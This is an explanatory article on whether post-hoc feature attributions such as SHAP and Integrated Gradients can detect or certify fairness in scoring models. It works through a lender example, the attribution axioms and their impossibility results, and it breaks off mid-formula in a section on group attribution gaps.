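# Can post-hoc explanations tell fair models from unfair ones? The impossibility results and their assumptions

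## What would an explanation have to show to certify that a model is fair?

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to score people, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to trace how an input became an output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's outputs that a separate method produces after training. The most widely used kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (such as income, debt or age) a number for its share in one output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both from 2017, are among the best-known attribution methods.

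People now read these numbers as evidence about discrimination. They reason that if the number for sex or race is close to zero, the model ignores sex and race and so treats everyone fairly. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles on explanations and fairness and found that many used explanations to report on fairness, and that many were vague about how an explanation was supposed to contribute to fairness. Certifying a model means establishing that it is fair, with a bound on the chance of passing an unfair one. Whether attributions can do that depends on what "fair" means and what an attribution measures, neither of which is obvious.

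### A lender's scoring model

Suppose a lender knows four facts about each applicant for a personal loan: income, existing debt, home district, and membership of one of two groups. The groups stand for a characteristic such as race, on which the lender may not base decisions, so group membership is the protected attribute, A, with values 0 and 1. District is a proxy for A, meaning a permitted feature that is correlated with A and can stand in for it. In this example, 80% of group 1 live in the east of the city, compared with 20% of group 0. A trained model f turns the four facts into a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. We write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay.

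Two features are enough for most of the arithmetic. Let h be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, suppose that half of each group earns a high income, and let the score be

f(h, A) = 0.4 + 0.4h − 0.2hA

Low earners score 0.4 in both groups. A high income adds 0.4 in group 0 but only 0.2 in group 1, so high earners score 0.8 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1.

### Four meanings of "fair"

Demographic parity requires that the lender approve the same share of each group:

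P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The model above passes. It approves exactly the high earners, who make up half of each group. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates or average outputs, is zero for acceptances but 0.1 for average scores (0.6 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1), so even this simple measure depends on which output one uses. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats an older complaint about demographic parity: a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate.

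Their own proposal, equalized odds, compares like with like:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. A lender can meet this requirement and still violate demographic parity. If 90% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would repay, a lender with perfect foresight who approves exactly those applicants satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points.

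Counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant at a time. It requires that her score would not change had she belonged to the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every alternative group a′. Here Ŷ stands for the score itself, X for the applicant's other features, and "A←a′" for the world in which her group had been a′ while her unobserved background circumstances stayed as they are. The two-feature model fails: a high earner in group 1 scores 0.6 and would have scored 0.8 (assuming that group has no effect on income). Note that the counterfactual is more than an edit to one cell of a spreadsheet. If belonging to a group affects where people live, then changing the group changes the district as well, and an auditor needs a causal model to say by how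 much. Data alone do not supply one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that for any predictor that respects demographic parity but ignores causal assumptions, an adversary can pick a causal story that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.

Procedural fairness is the requirement that the reasons for a decision, and not only its outcome, do not depend on the protected attribute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, let Φ(x) stand for the model's decision process on applicant x and require

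d(Φ(x), Φ(x′)) ≈ 0 whenever x and x′ are similar and come from different groups

where d measures the distance between two processes. For the lender this means counting income and debt in the same way for similar applicants from either group. The two-feature model does not: it approves both high earners, but the same income is worth half as much to one of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, illustrate the idea with a similar pair of loan applicants. Both receive approval, yet one loses more for debt and the other gains more for income.

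There is a catch in how this last notion becomes measurable. Nobody can observe Φ directly in a complex model, so Wang and colleagues put the applicant's attribution in its place. Popoola and Sheppard go further and define the requirement on explanations from the start: among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations must be the same in both groups,

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = b)

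with E for the explanation and X_rel for those features. That is a condition on explanations. It is a condition on the model's reasons only if the explanations match the reasons, which is exactly what is in dispute.

An auditor can check demographic parity and equalized odds without an explanation, by counting decisions, group labels and repayments (though a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid). But Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can give identical results on every test that uses only outcomes, predictions and group membership, even though the variables depend on each other in different ways and one situation may therefore be fairer than the other. If explanations can add anything to these tests, it is information about the reasons for a model's decisions.

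### What an attribution measures

An attribution divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the score at a baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs with which her case is compared. Without a baseline, the numbers would not be shares of anything. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what happens when the cause is absent.

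SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows its formula from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when the features in the set S take the applicant's values and the baseline stands in for the rest. The share of feature i, its Shapley value, is

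φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when feature i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Two features can be added in only two orders, so each order has weight ½.

Consider a high earner in group 1, and take a low earner in group 0 as the baseline. Then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0.4, v({h}) = f(1, 0) = 0.8, v({A}) = f(0, 1) = 0.4 and v({h, A}) = f(1, 1) = 0.6. The shares are

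φ(income) = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3

φ(group) = ½(0.4 − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.1

The attributions sum to 0.2, the difference between her score and the baseline's, as one of the method's axioms requires. So far, they seem to show that group membership lowered her score. We now keep the model and the applicant the same and change only the baseline.

| Baseline | Average score on the baseline | Share of income | Share of group |
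|---|---|---|---|
| A low earner in group 0 | 0.40 | +0.300 | −0.100 |
| A low earner in group 1 | 0.40 | +0.200 | 0 |
| All applicants, four types equally common | 0.55 | +0.125 | −0.075 |

If the baseline applicant is from her own group, group membership correctly receives a share of exactly zero, because the two applicants do not differ in group. The same thing happens, less visibly, with the common practice of setting every baseline feature to zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the effect for images, where zero-valued inputs never show up in the attribution. In the lender's coding, members of group 0 would always receive a share of zero for group.

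A baseline made up of many people also requires choosing how to fill in the features outside S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three ways to fill them in. One can take them from a single reference applicant, draw them from the population without regard to the features in S (the marginal rule), or draw them only from people who share the values in S (the conditional rule). The marginal and conditional rules agree in general only when the features are independent, and the lender's district and group are not. Suppose a model uses only district. Under the conditional rule, learning an applicant's group changes the expected district and therefore the expected score, so group can receive a share of the attribution even though the model never uses it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional rule, then offer approximations that assume independence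 and so amount to the marginal rule.

Integrated Gradients works with slopes. Write x for the applicant and x′ for a single baseline input; the method moves along the straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope of the score with respect to feature i on the way, and multiplies by the distance covered in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Integrated Gradients gives the same answer as SHAP, 0.3 and −0.1, for the two-feature model and the baseline in the table's top row, if h and A are allowed to vary continuously. But the two methods give different answers for min(x₁, x₂), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues that could be read as a credit limit equal to the smaller of two amounts. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients credits the whole limit to x₁, because the smaller amount sets the limit.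 The Shapley formula credits ½ to each, because raising only one amount from zero leaves the limit at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the model could settle it.

The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ at the applicant's own values, needs no baseline, but it gives only the effect of a tiny change. If a score rises with income up to a cap and is flat afterwards, an applicant well above the cap has a gradient of zero for income, even though her income gave her the full score. Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid this problem.

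*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

### Where to look, what to detect, what to certify

How good an attribution has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to suggest what to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on examples it had not seen. LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Checking the training data confirmed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An attribution that is often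 wrong can still be useful here, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check.

Detecting unfairness requires more, because the auditor must establish that this particular model treats people unfairly. The auditor can miss some unfair models, but a finding of unfairness must be well supported. In the lender's case, the auditor can support one with little help from the attribution. If the auditor scores the high earner from group 1 again with her group switched and gets 0.8 instead of 0.6, that proves the model uses group.

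Certification is a claim about everything the auditor did not find. It requires a small number δ, fixed in advance, such that

P(the audit passes f) ≤ δ for every unfair model f that the auditor cannot rule out beforehand

An audit that fails every model trivially meets the requirement to fail every unfair one, so a useful audit must also pass fair models with high probability. The requirement is hard to meet because it covers every unfair model. A detector that misses one kind of unfair model can still be useful for finding others, but a certificate that misses it is worthless against a lender whose model is of that kind, whether by accident or by design.

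The metric of Wang and colleagues shows how easily detecting unfairness can be confused with certifying fairness. They draw 50 people at random from each group, match each with the most similar person in the other group, compute SHAP attributions for the resulting 100 pairs, and test whether the two groups' attributions differ in distribution. If the p-value is above 0.05, they class the model as procedurally fair. On nine datasets, the metric separated models built to be fair from models built to be unfair, with values near 1 for the fair ones (except on the small German credit dataset) and near 0 for the unfair ones. This is decent evidence that the metric detects the unfairness they built in. But they confirmed that the unfair models were unfair by checking that SHAP gave the protected attribute opposite effects in the two groups, so the experiment could not include a model whose unfairness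 SHAP does not show. A high p-value also means only that the test found no difference, and it puts no bound on how often an unfair model is classed as fair.

Deck and colleagues warn against treating explanations as a "fairness proof". Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness. Whether that is right depends on which unfair models the auditor has to allow for and how the method accesses the model, and a blanket statement leaves out both conditions.

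### From attribution to use, from use to fairness

An auditor who passes the lender's model because its attributions give group a near-zero share has made two inferences. The first is that the model does not use group, and the second is that the model is therefore fair.

Both steps appear in published research. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that inferred use from attribution, treating rules with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on patients' survival. One article that Deck and colleagues reviewed defines an algorithm as fair if it makes no explicit use of protected features. Others take both steps, reading a low attribution for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of demographic parity.

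The inference from attribution to use already failed in the middle row of the table. One might hope that a better baseline, made up of all applicants, would cure the problem. It does not. Change the lender's model so that high earners score 0.8 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1, while low earners score 0.2 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The high earner from group 1 now loses 0.1 because of her group. Against the whole pool of applicants, v(∅) = 0.55, v({h}) = 0.75, v({A}) = 0.6 and v({h, A}) = 0.7, so

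φ(group) = ½(0.6 − 0.55) + ½(0.7 − 0.75) = 0

Her penalty and group 1's advantage among low earners cancel in the average. Low earners in this model receive non-zero shares for group, so an auditor who checked every type of applicant would notice them. An auditor who relied only on this applicant's explanation would wrongly tell her that her group made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar general theorem for every method that satisfies two of the axioms shared by SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

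Even if the attribution is right and the model ignores group, the model can still be unfair. Suppose the lender approves everyone in the west of the city and refuses everyone in the east. This model never reads A, yet it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, because location is a proxy for group. Computer scientists call the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". Inferring fairness from non-use is safe only if fairness is defined as not reading the protected attribute, and then the conclusion just restates the premise.

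It can also fail in the other direction. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In the simplest linear version, the preference for red is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is race, and accidents depend only on U. An insurer who predicts from X alone overcharges the group that likes red cars. An insurer who also uses race can compute U = X − A and charge only for aggressiveness. Only the second model, which uses race, is counterfactually fair. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP share of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average. If half the drivers are in each group, this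 formula gives race a share of +½ or −½ in every prediction of the fair model and zero in every prediction of the unfair one.

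## What do the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients guarantee?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that satisfies a particular short list of reasonable axioms, although the uniqueness theorems needed some repairs. Users often defend the methods on this ground. But the axioms are rules for dividing a number among features, and very little about fairness follows from them. SHAP still satisfies all of its axioms when it makes the insurer's fair model look worse than the unfair one.

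### Four rules for dividing a total

Shapley proved the original theorem in 1953, for cooperative games. The symbols v(S) and φᵢ keep their meanings from the SHAP formula.

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score on the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = v(F) − v(∅)

Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that always make the same difference:

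if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ

The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a feature that never makes any difference:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0

Additivity concerns two games, v and w, with the same players. When the players divide the sum of the two winnings, each player's share must be the sum of her shares in the separate games:

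φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w)

(The entry in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has only three axioms, because Shapley folded completeness and the dummy axiom into one.)

The Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which can be applied to the lender's two-feature model. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which is worth 1 if every player in some set T takes part and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, the dummy axiom gives zero to players outside T, while symmetry and completeness give 1/|T| to each player in T. By additivity, a player's share in the original game is the weighted sum of its shares in the simple games. When a high earner in group 1 is compared with a low earner in group 0, the difference in the score 0.4 + 0.4h − 0.2hA breaks up into 0.4 for income alone, nothing for group alone, and −0.2 for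 the two together. Splitting the last term equally gives income 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and group −0.1, the same numbers as before.

The −0.1 arises because the model takes 0.2 away from high earners in group 1 and from nobody else. Symmetry splits this penalty evenly between group and income, so half of it appears as a smaller credit for income, and anyone who reads group's share as the whole penalty underestimates it by half. The even split is a convention for dividing up interactions and isn't based on anything about the lender.

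The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness and linearity. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), linearity requires each feature's share to come from its own function alone. Linearity follows from the axioms above if the marginal rule fills in the absent features. By additivity, the share of feature i in f is the sum of its shares in f₁, f₂ and so on. The dummy axiom makes its share zero in every function except fᵢ, and completeness makes its share in fᵢ equal to fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ on the baseline.

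### The uniqueness theorem for SHAP

Lundberg and Lee extended Shapley's result to machine-learning models, using three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set S in model f′ as it does in model f, its share in f′ must be at least as large as in f. They proved that, for a given way of treating absent features, only the Shapley formula has all three properties.

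Lundberg and Lee's theorem is false as stated. They adapted a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young that also assumes symmetry, and argued that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another, located the faulty step and proved a corrected theorem that assumes symmetry. Both counterexamples use a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes to the model's output. In the lender's model, this method gives income 0.4 and group −0.2 if income is added first, or income 0.2 and group 0 if group is added first. Both orders satisfy all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, so the symmetry axiom is needed to rule out a method that gives this applicant's group a share of zero.

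### The uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues stated their axioms for the model f rather than for a game built from it. Their dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any variable on which f does not mathematically depend. They also required implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ.

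A path method follows a route from the baseline to the applicant and credits each feature with the part of the change in score that comes from that feature's movement. One such route changes the features one at a time in a fixed order, and the Shapley formula averages over all the orders. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, and the Shapley formula is such an average.

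This theorem also needed repair, because its claim about path methods comes from an economic result about sharing costs. That result assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative, but a credit score can fall when a feature rises. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that methods whose paths double back satisfy the listed axioms but fall outside the class the economic theorem describes. They restored the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative shares when the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They also cited Lerma and Lucas's observation that other single-path methods satisfy all the original axioms, including symmetry.

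Sundararajan and Najmi traced the difference between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula to one further axiom for each. Suppose the score is (x₁ + x₂)³, the baseline is zero, and the applicant has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, which leaves 216 points to divide between the features. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as their values, while the Shapley formula gives them 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires that ratio whenever the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The Shapley formula satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it never lowers that feature's share. Choosing between the methods means choosing between these axioms, and neither has any obvious bearing on discrimination.

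Implementation invariance limits what attributions can reveal about procedural fairness. It requires attributions to depend only on the function a network computes, so anyone who could query the model on every possible input could work them out. They summarise how outputs vary with inputs and contain no further information about the process inside. SHAP also satisfies this axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), but some fast approximations do not. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, divides the product x₁x₂x₃ into ¼, ¼ and ½ or into ½, ¼ and ¼, depending on which multiplication the network performs first. This extra sensitivity is to the order of arithmetic, which is not what people usually mean by a lender's reasons.

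### What the theorems leave open

Each theorem holds for a fixed game or a fixed baseline, and none of them helps to choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi list nine earlier approaches that apply the Shapley value or a close relative to models, and observe that their results are very different, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". "Meaningless" is slightly too strong, because the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the value of the same game. But the auditor makes her most important choices earlier, when she decides which game to use.

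A baseline chosen for a good reason can make explanations useless for an audit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may be best served by a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, so that the explanation covers only features she can change. This is sensible if she wants to know how to get a loan later, but it also guarantees that race and sex get a share of zero, however the model uses them. A lender could follow this advice in good faith and satisfy every axiom, and none of its explanations would show the model using protected attributes.

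### Groups and outcomes are missing from the axioms

The axioms refer to the model, the applicant and the baseline, but not to protected attributes, group membership or whether anyone repaid. In Shapley's own version, symmetry requires that renaming the players change only the names attached to their shares, so the method must treat a column labeled "race" the same way as one labeled "debt".

Because of this omission, attributions alone cannot show whether a model satisfies equalized odds. Suppose again that half of each group earns a high income, and that a lender approves exactly the high earners. In one city, exactly the high earners would repay, so the lender satisfies equalized odds. In another city, only the high earners in group 0 would repay, but everyone in group 1 would. There the lender violates equalized odds, because among applicants who would repay, it approves all of group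 0 and only half of group 1. Every attribution is the same in both cities because the model, the applicants and the baseline are the same.

Completeness gives an indirect link to demographic parity, because attributions averaged over a group must add up to that group's average score minus the baseline's. The only direct link between the axioms and fairness is the dummy axiom, and it runs one way:

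f does not use feature i ⟹ φᵢ = 0

If the dummy axiom holds for the model and the software computes the share exactly, a non-zero share for group proves that the model uses group. A share of zero does not prove that the model ignores group, as the high earner whose penalty cancelled in the average showed. An auditor can therefore use the axiom to detect the use of a protected attribute, but not to certify that the model doesn't use one.

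Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity axiom partly supplies the converse. It requires a feature to have a non-zero share when the applicant and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. If the lender compares a high earner in group 1 with a baseline high earner in group 0, income has a zero share, so completeness forces the share of group to be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is the full penalty. But the lender could find this penalty without any theory of attribution by switching the applicant's group and scoring her again, and the result covers only this applicant.

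### When the protected attribute is a copy of income

Whether even the one-way guarantee holds depends on how the method treats absent features. SHAP with the marginal rule is known as interventional SHAP, and SHAP with the conditional rule as conditional SHAP. They differ most clearly in an extreme case where the model uses only income, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the protected attribute x₂ is an exact copy of income in the population. Both features are centered so that their average is zero, and both equal x for the applicant being explained.

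Three of the four values of the game do not depend on the rule: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = x and v({1, 2}) = x. The rules disagree about v({2}), the expected score when only the protected attribute takes her value. Interventional SHAP draws incomes from the whole population regardless of x₂, so v({2}) = 0 and

φ₁ = ½(x − 0) + ½(x − 0) = x

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(x − x) = 0

Conditional SHAP draws incomes only from people whose protected attribute equals x. All of them have income x, so v({2}) = x and

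φ₁ = ½(x − 0) + ½(x − x) = x/2

φ₂ = ½(x − 0) + ½(x − x) = x/2

The interventional answer is (x, 0), and the conditional answer is (x/2, x/2). Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. It still satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, because x₂ changes v even though it doesn't change the model's output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that only the interventional version guarantees zero credit for an unused feature. Linearity also fails in this example, because x₁ does not get full credit for its own function. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore applies to interventional SHAP but not to conditional SHAP with correlated features.

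The same effect occurs when features are correlated but not exact copies. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model with correlated features in which an unused feature gets as large a conditional share as one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero shares to the other seven. They add that a tiny amount of noise in the data would give all ten features identical shares. With noise, no two patients have the same value for any feature, so whichever feature is added first identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional SHAP could lead someone checking for fairness to believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores.

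Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional SHAP over conditional SHAP. They draw on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a variable's value and setting it, and conclude that dropping a feature should not change the distribution of the others. On their account, Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP is mistaken, but the approximation Lundberg and Lee offered for convenience is conceptually correct. This seems right if the auditor wants to know whether the model uses the protected attribute. Conditional SHAP cannot tell her, because it returns (x/2, x/2) both for the model that uses only income and for one that uses only the protected attribute.

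Concern about proxies is one reason to prefer conditional SHAP. The lender from the earlier example approves everyone in the west and refuses everyone in the east, and its applicants fall into two groups of equal size. Interventional SHAP assigns the group feature zero for every applicant. Conditional SHAP assigns it −0.15 for everyone in group 1 and +0.15 for everyone in group 0, which reflects a large disparity in approvals. But the −0.15 is half the difference between group 1's approval rate of 20% and the overall rate of 50%, so the auditor could have found the disparity by counting approvals, without estimating any conditional distributions.

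To compute v({2}) in the copy example, the interventional version must score people whose income differs from their protected attribute, but no such people exist. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on that feature combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort attributions. Neither version measures counterfactual fairness, because "interventional" refers only to overwriting a value in the model's input.

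*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) rejects Shapley-based explanations for most purposes. It argues that the game-theoretic formulation does not match what people want from an explanation, and that Shapley values are safe only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Asking whether a model uses a feature is close to such a setting, but only when the interventional share is not zero.

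### Conflicts with other things people want

Several proofs show that attributions cannot have every property one might want. These proofs predate the fairness results or are independent of them, and none involves groups.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, considered models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks. Within each region of inputs, such a model follows one formula, w·x + b. They wanted attributions to have two properties. Everyone in a region should get the same attribution, since the same formula scored them all, and one should be able to compute the output from the attribution and the input. With d features, the formula has d + 1 numbers (d weights and a constant), while the attribution has only d. If the attribution varies continuously with the formula's numbers, two different formulas must share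 an attribution, so the output cannot always be computed from it and the input. Plain gradients have only the first property. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its attributions vary even among people whom the model scores by the same formula. A metric that compares attributions between groups can therefore find a difference that does not reflect a difference in treatment. Srinivas and Fleuret's solution was to attribute the output to the network's internal constants as well as its inputs.

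Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust for every model. An attribution provides recourse if it points a refused applicant towards a change within her reach that would reverse the decision. It is robust if it varies continuously with the input. Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 10,000 and, under a separate scheme, loans of 20,000 or more, and that applicants can adjust their request by at most 6,000. An applicant who asks for 12,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so her attribution for loan size must be negative, while at 18,000 it must be positive because she can succeed only by asking for more. A robust attribution must therefore be zero at some amount in between, where it gives her no direction even though a successful request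 is within reach. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients varies continuously with the input if the model is smooth enough, so it must fail to provide recourse for some smooth models. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of several attributions instead of one.

The third conflict concerns what it means for a feature to matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) starts from rule-based explanations, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A set is irreducible if removing any member breaks the guarantee, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set. The paper proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023)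 adds that irrelevant features can get non-zero values and relevant ones zero, and proposes a different measure that is consistent with relevance.

For fairness, these two errors are not equally serious. Suppose a lender approves all high earners, and approves low earners only if they belong to group 0. A high income guarantees approval, so group is irrelevant to the approval of a high earner in group 1. Against a baseline of all four types in equal numbers, v(∅) = ¾, v({h}) = 1, v({A}) = ½ and v({h, A}) = 1, so

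φ(group) = ½(½ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = −⅛

This is misleading about why she was approved, but it correctly shows that the lender's rule uses group, which disadvantages low earners in group 1. The opposite error, giving a relevant feature a share of zero, would let a discriminatory model through. It occurs in the earlier model where the high earner in group 1 scored 0.7 and her penalty cancelled. Only her income and group together guarantee that score, so group is relevant, but its share is zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common such functions are.

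## Can attributions show that groups are treated unequally?

An attribution explains one applicant's score, but discrimination often concerns how whole groups are treated. Because of completeness, attributions averaged over each group account exactly for the difference between the groups' average scores, and several methods use this to show which features produce the difference. But anyone can calculate that difference without attributions, and its division among features can look alarming when a lender accepts both groups at the same rate, or harmless when it accepts them at different rates.

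### From individual shares to a gap between groups

Write b for the average score on the baseline. Completeness holds for each applicant x separately:

Σᵢ φᵢ(x) = f(x) − b

Now average both sides over the members of group 0, and then over the members of group 1:

Σᵢ E[φᵢ | A = 0] = E[f | A = 0] − b

Σᵢ E[φᵢ | A = 1] = E[f | A = 1] − b

If the baseline is the same for everyone, subtracting the second line from the first removes b:

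Σᵢ ( E[φᵢ | A = 0] − E[φᵢ | A = 1] ) = E[f | A = 0] − E[f | A = 1]

The right-hand side is the demographic parity gap in average scores. Each term on the left is one feature's attribution gap, the difference between its average share in group 0 and in group 1. The derivation uses only completeness, so it holds for Integrated Gradients and for both versions of SHAP.

In the lender's two-feature model, with all four types of applicant as the baseline, the shares are as follows.

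| Applicant | Score | Share of income | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earner, group 0 | 0.8 | +0.175 | +0.075 |
| Low earner, group 0 | 0.4 | −0.175 | +0.025 |
| High earner, group 1 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.075 |
| Low earner, group 1 | 0.4 | −0.125 | −0.025 |

Income's average share is zero in both groups. The average share of group membership is +0.05 in group 0 and −0.05 in group 1, so its attribution gap is 0.1, which is the whole difference between the groups' average scores of 0.6 and 0.5. This is correct because the groups have the same incomes and their scores differ only through A.

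The common baseline is essential. If the lender instead compares each applicant with the average member of their own group, b is 0.6 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. The summed attributions then average zero in each group, so the attribution gaps sum to zero however large the real gap is.

Even with a common baseline, the identity gives an auditor no new evidence that a gap exists, because she can subtract one group's average score from the other's without computing attributions. The identity also applies only to the output the method explains, which here is the score, not the approval decision.

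### Dividing the gap among features

Attributions can add a breakdown of the gap by feature. Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP with Su-In Lee, proposed in 2020 to compute the attribution gap of every feature and use the results to identify where a disparity comes from. SHAP's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* applies this to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. In the simulation, men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap must come from an error in the data or the model.

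When the tutorial lowers women's reported incomes, their predicted risk rises, and dividing the gap among the features correctly attributes it to reported income. A harder case has two errors that offset each other. The simulated records understate women's job histories, which makes women look riskier, and also understate their defaults, which makes them look safer. The model can learn the second error only through a feature correlated with sex, so the tutorial adds one, a score for purchases of "brand X". The overall gap is then too small to measure, but job history and the brand X score have clearly visible attribution gaps with opposite signs. These gaps are useful to know about because a woman who has never bought brand X gets a worse credit score than she should.

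However, the error is in the default records, not in the brand X score. The division assigns it to the score because the model picked it up through that feature. The tutorial separates the two sources of the gap by adding sex to the model as a feature. The part that came from the default records then moves to sex, while the part that came from job history stays where it was. The tutorial also acknowledges a limit that adding features does not remove. If women's reported incomes are lower, the attribution gap is the same whether the reports are wrong or women really earn less, and these call for different remedies.

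Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, build the gap into the game itself. They replace the score with

g(x, a) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / P(A = a)

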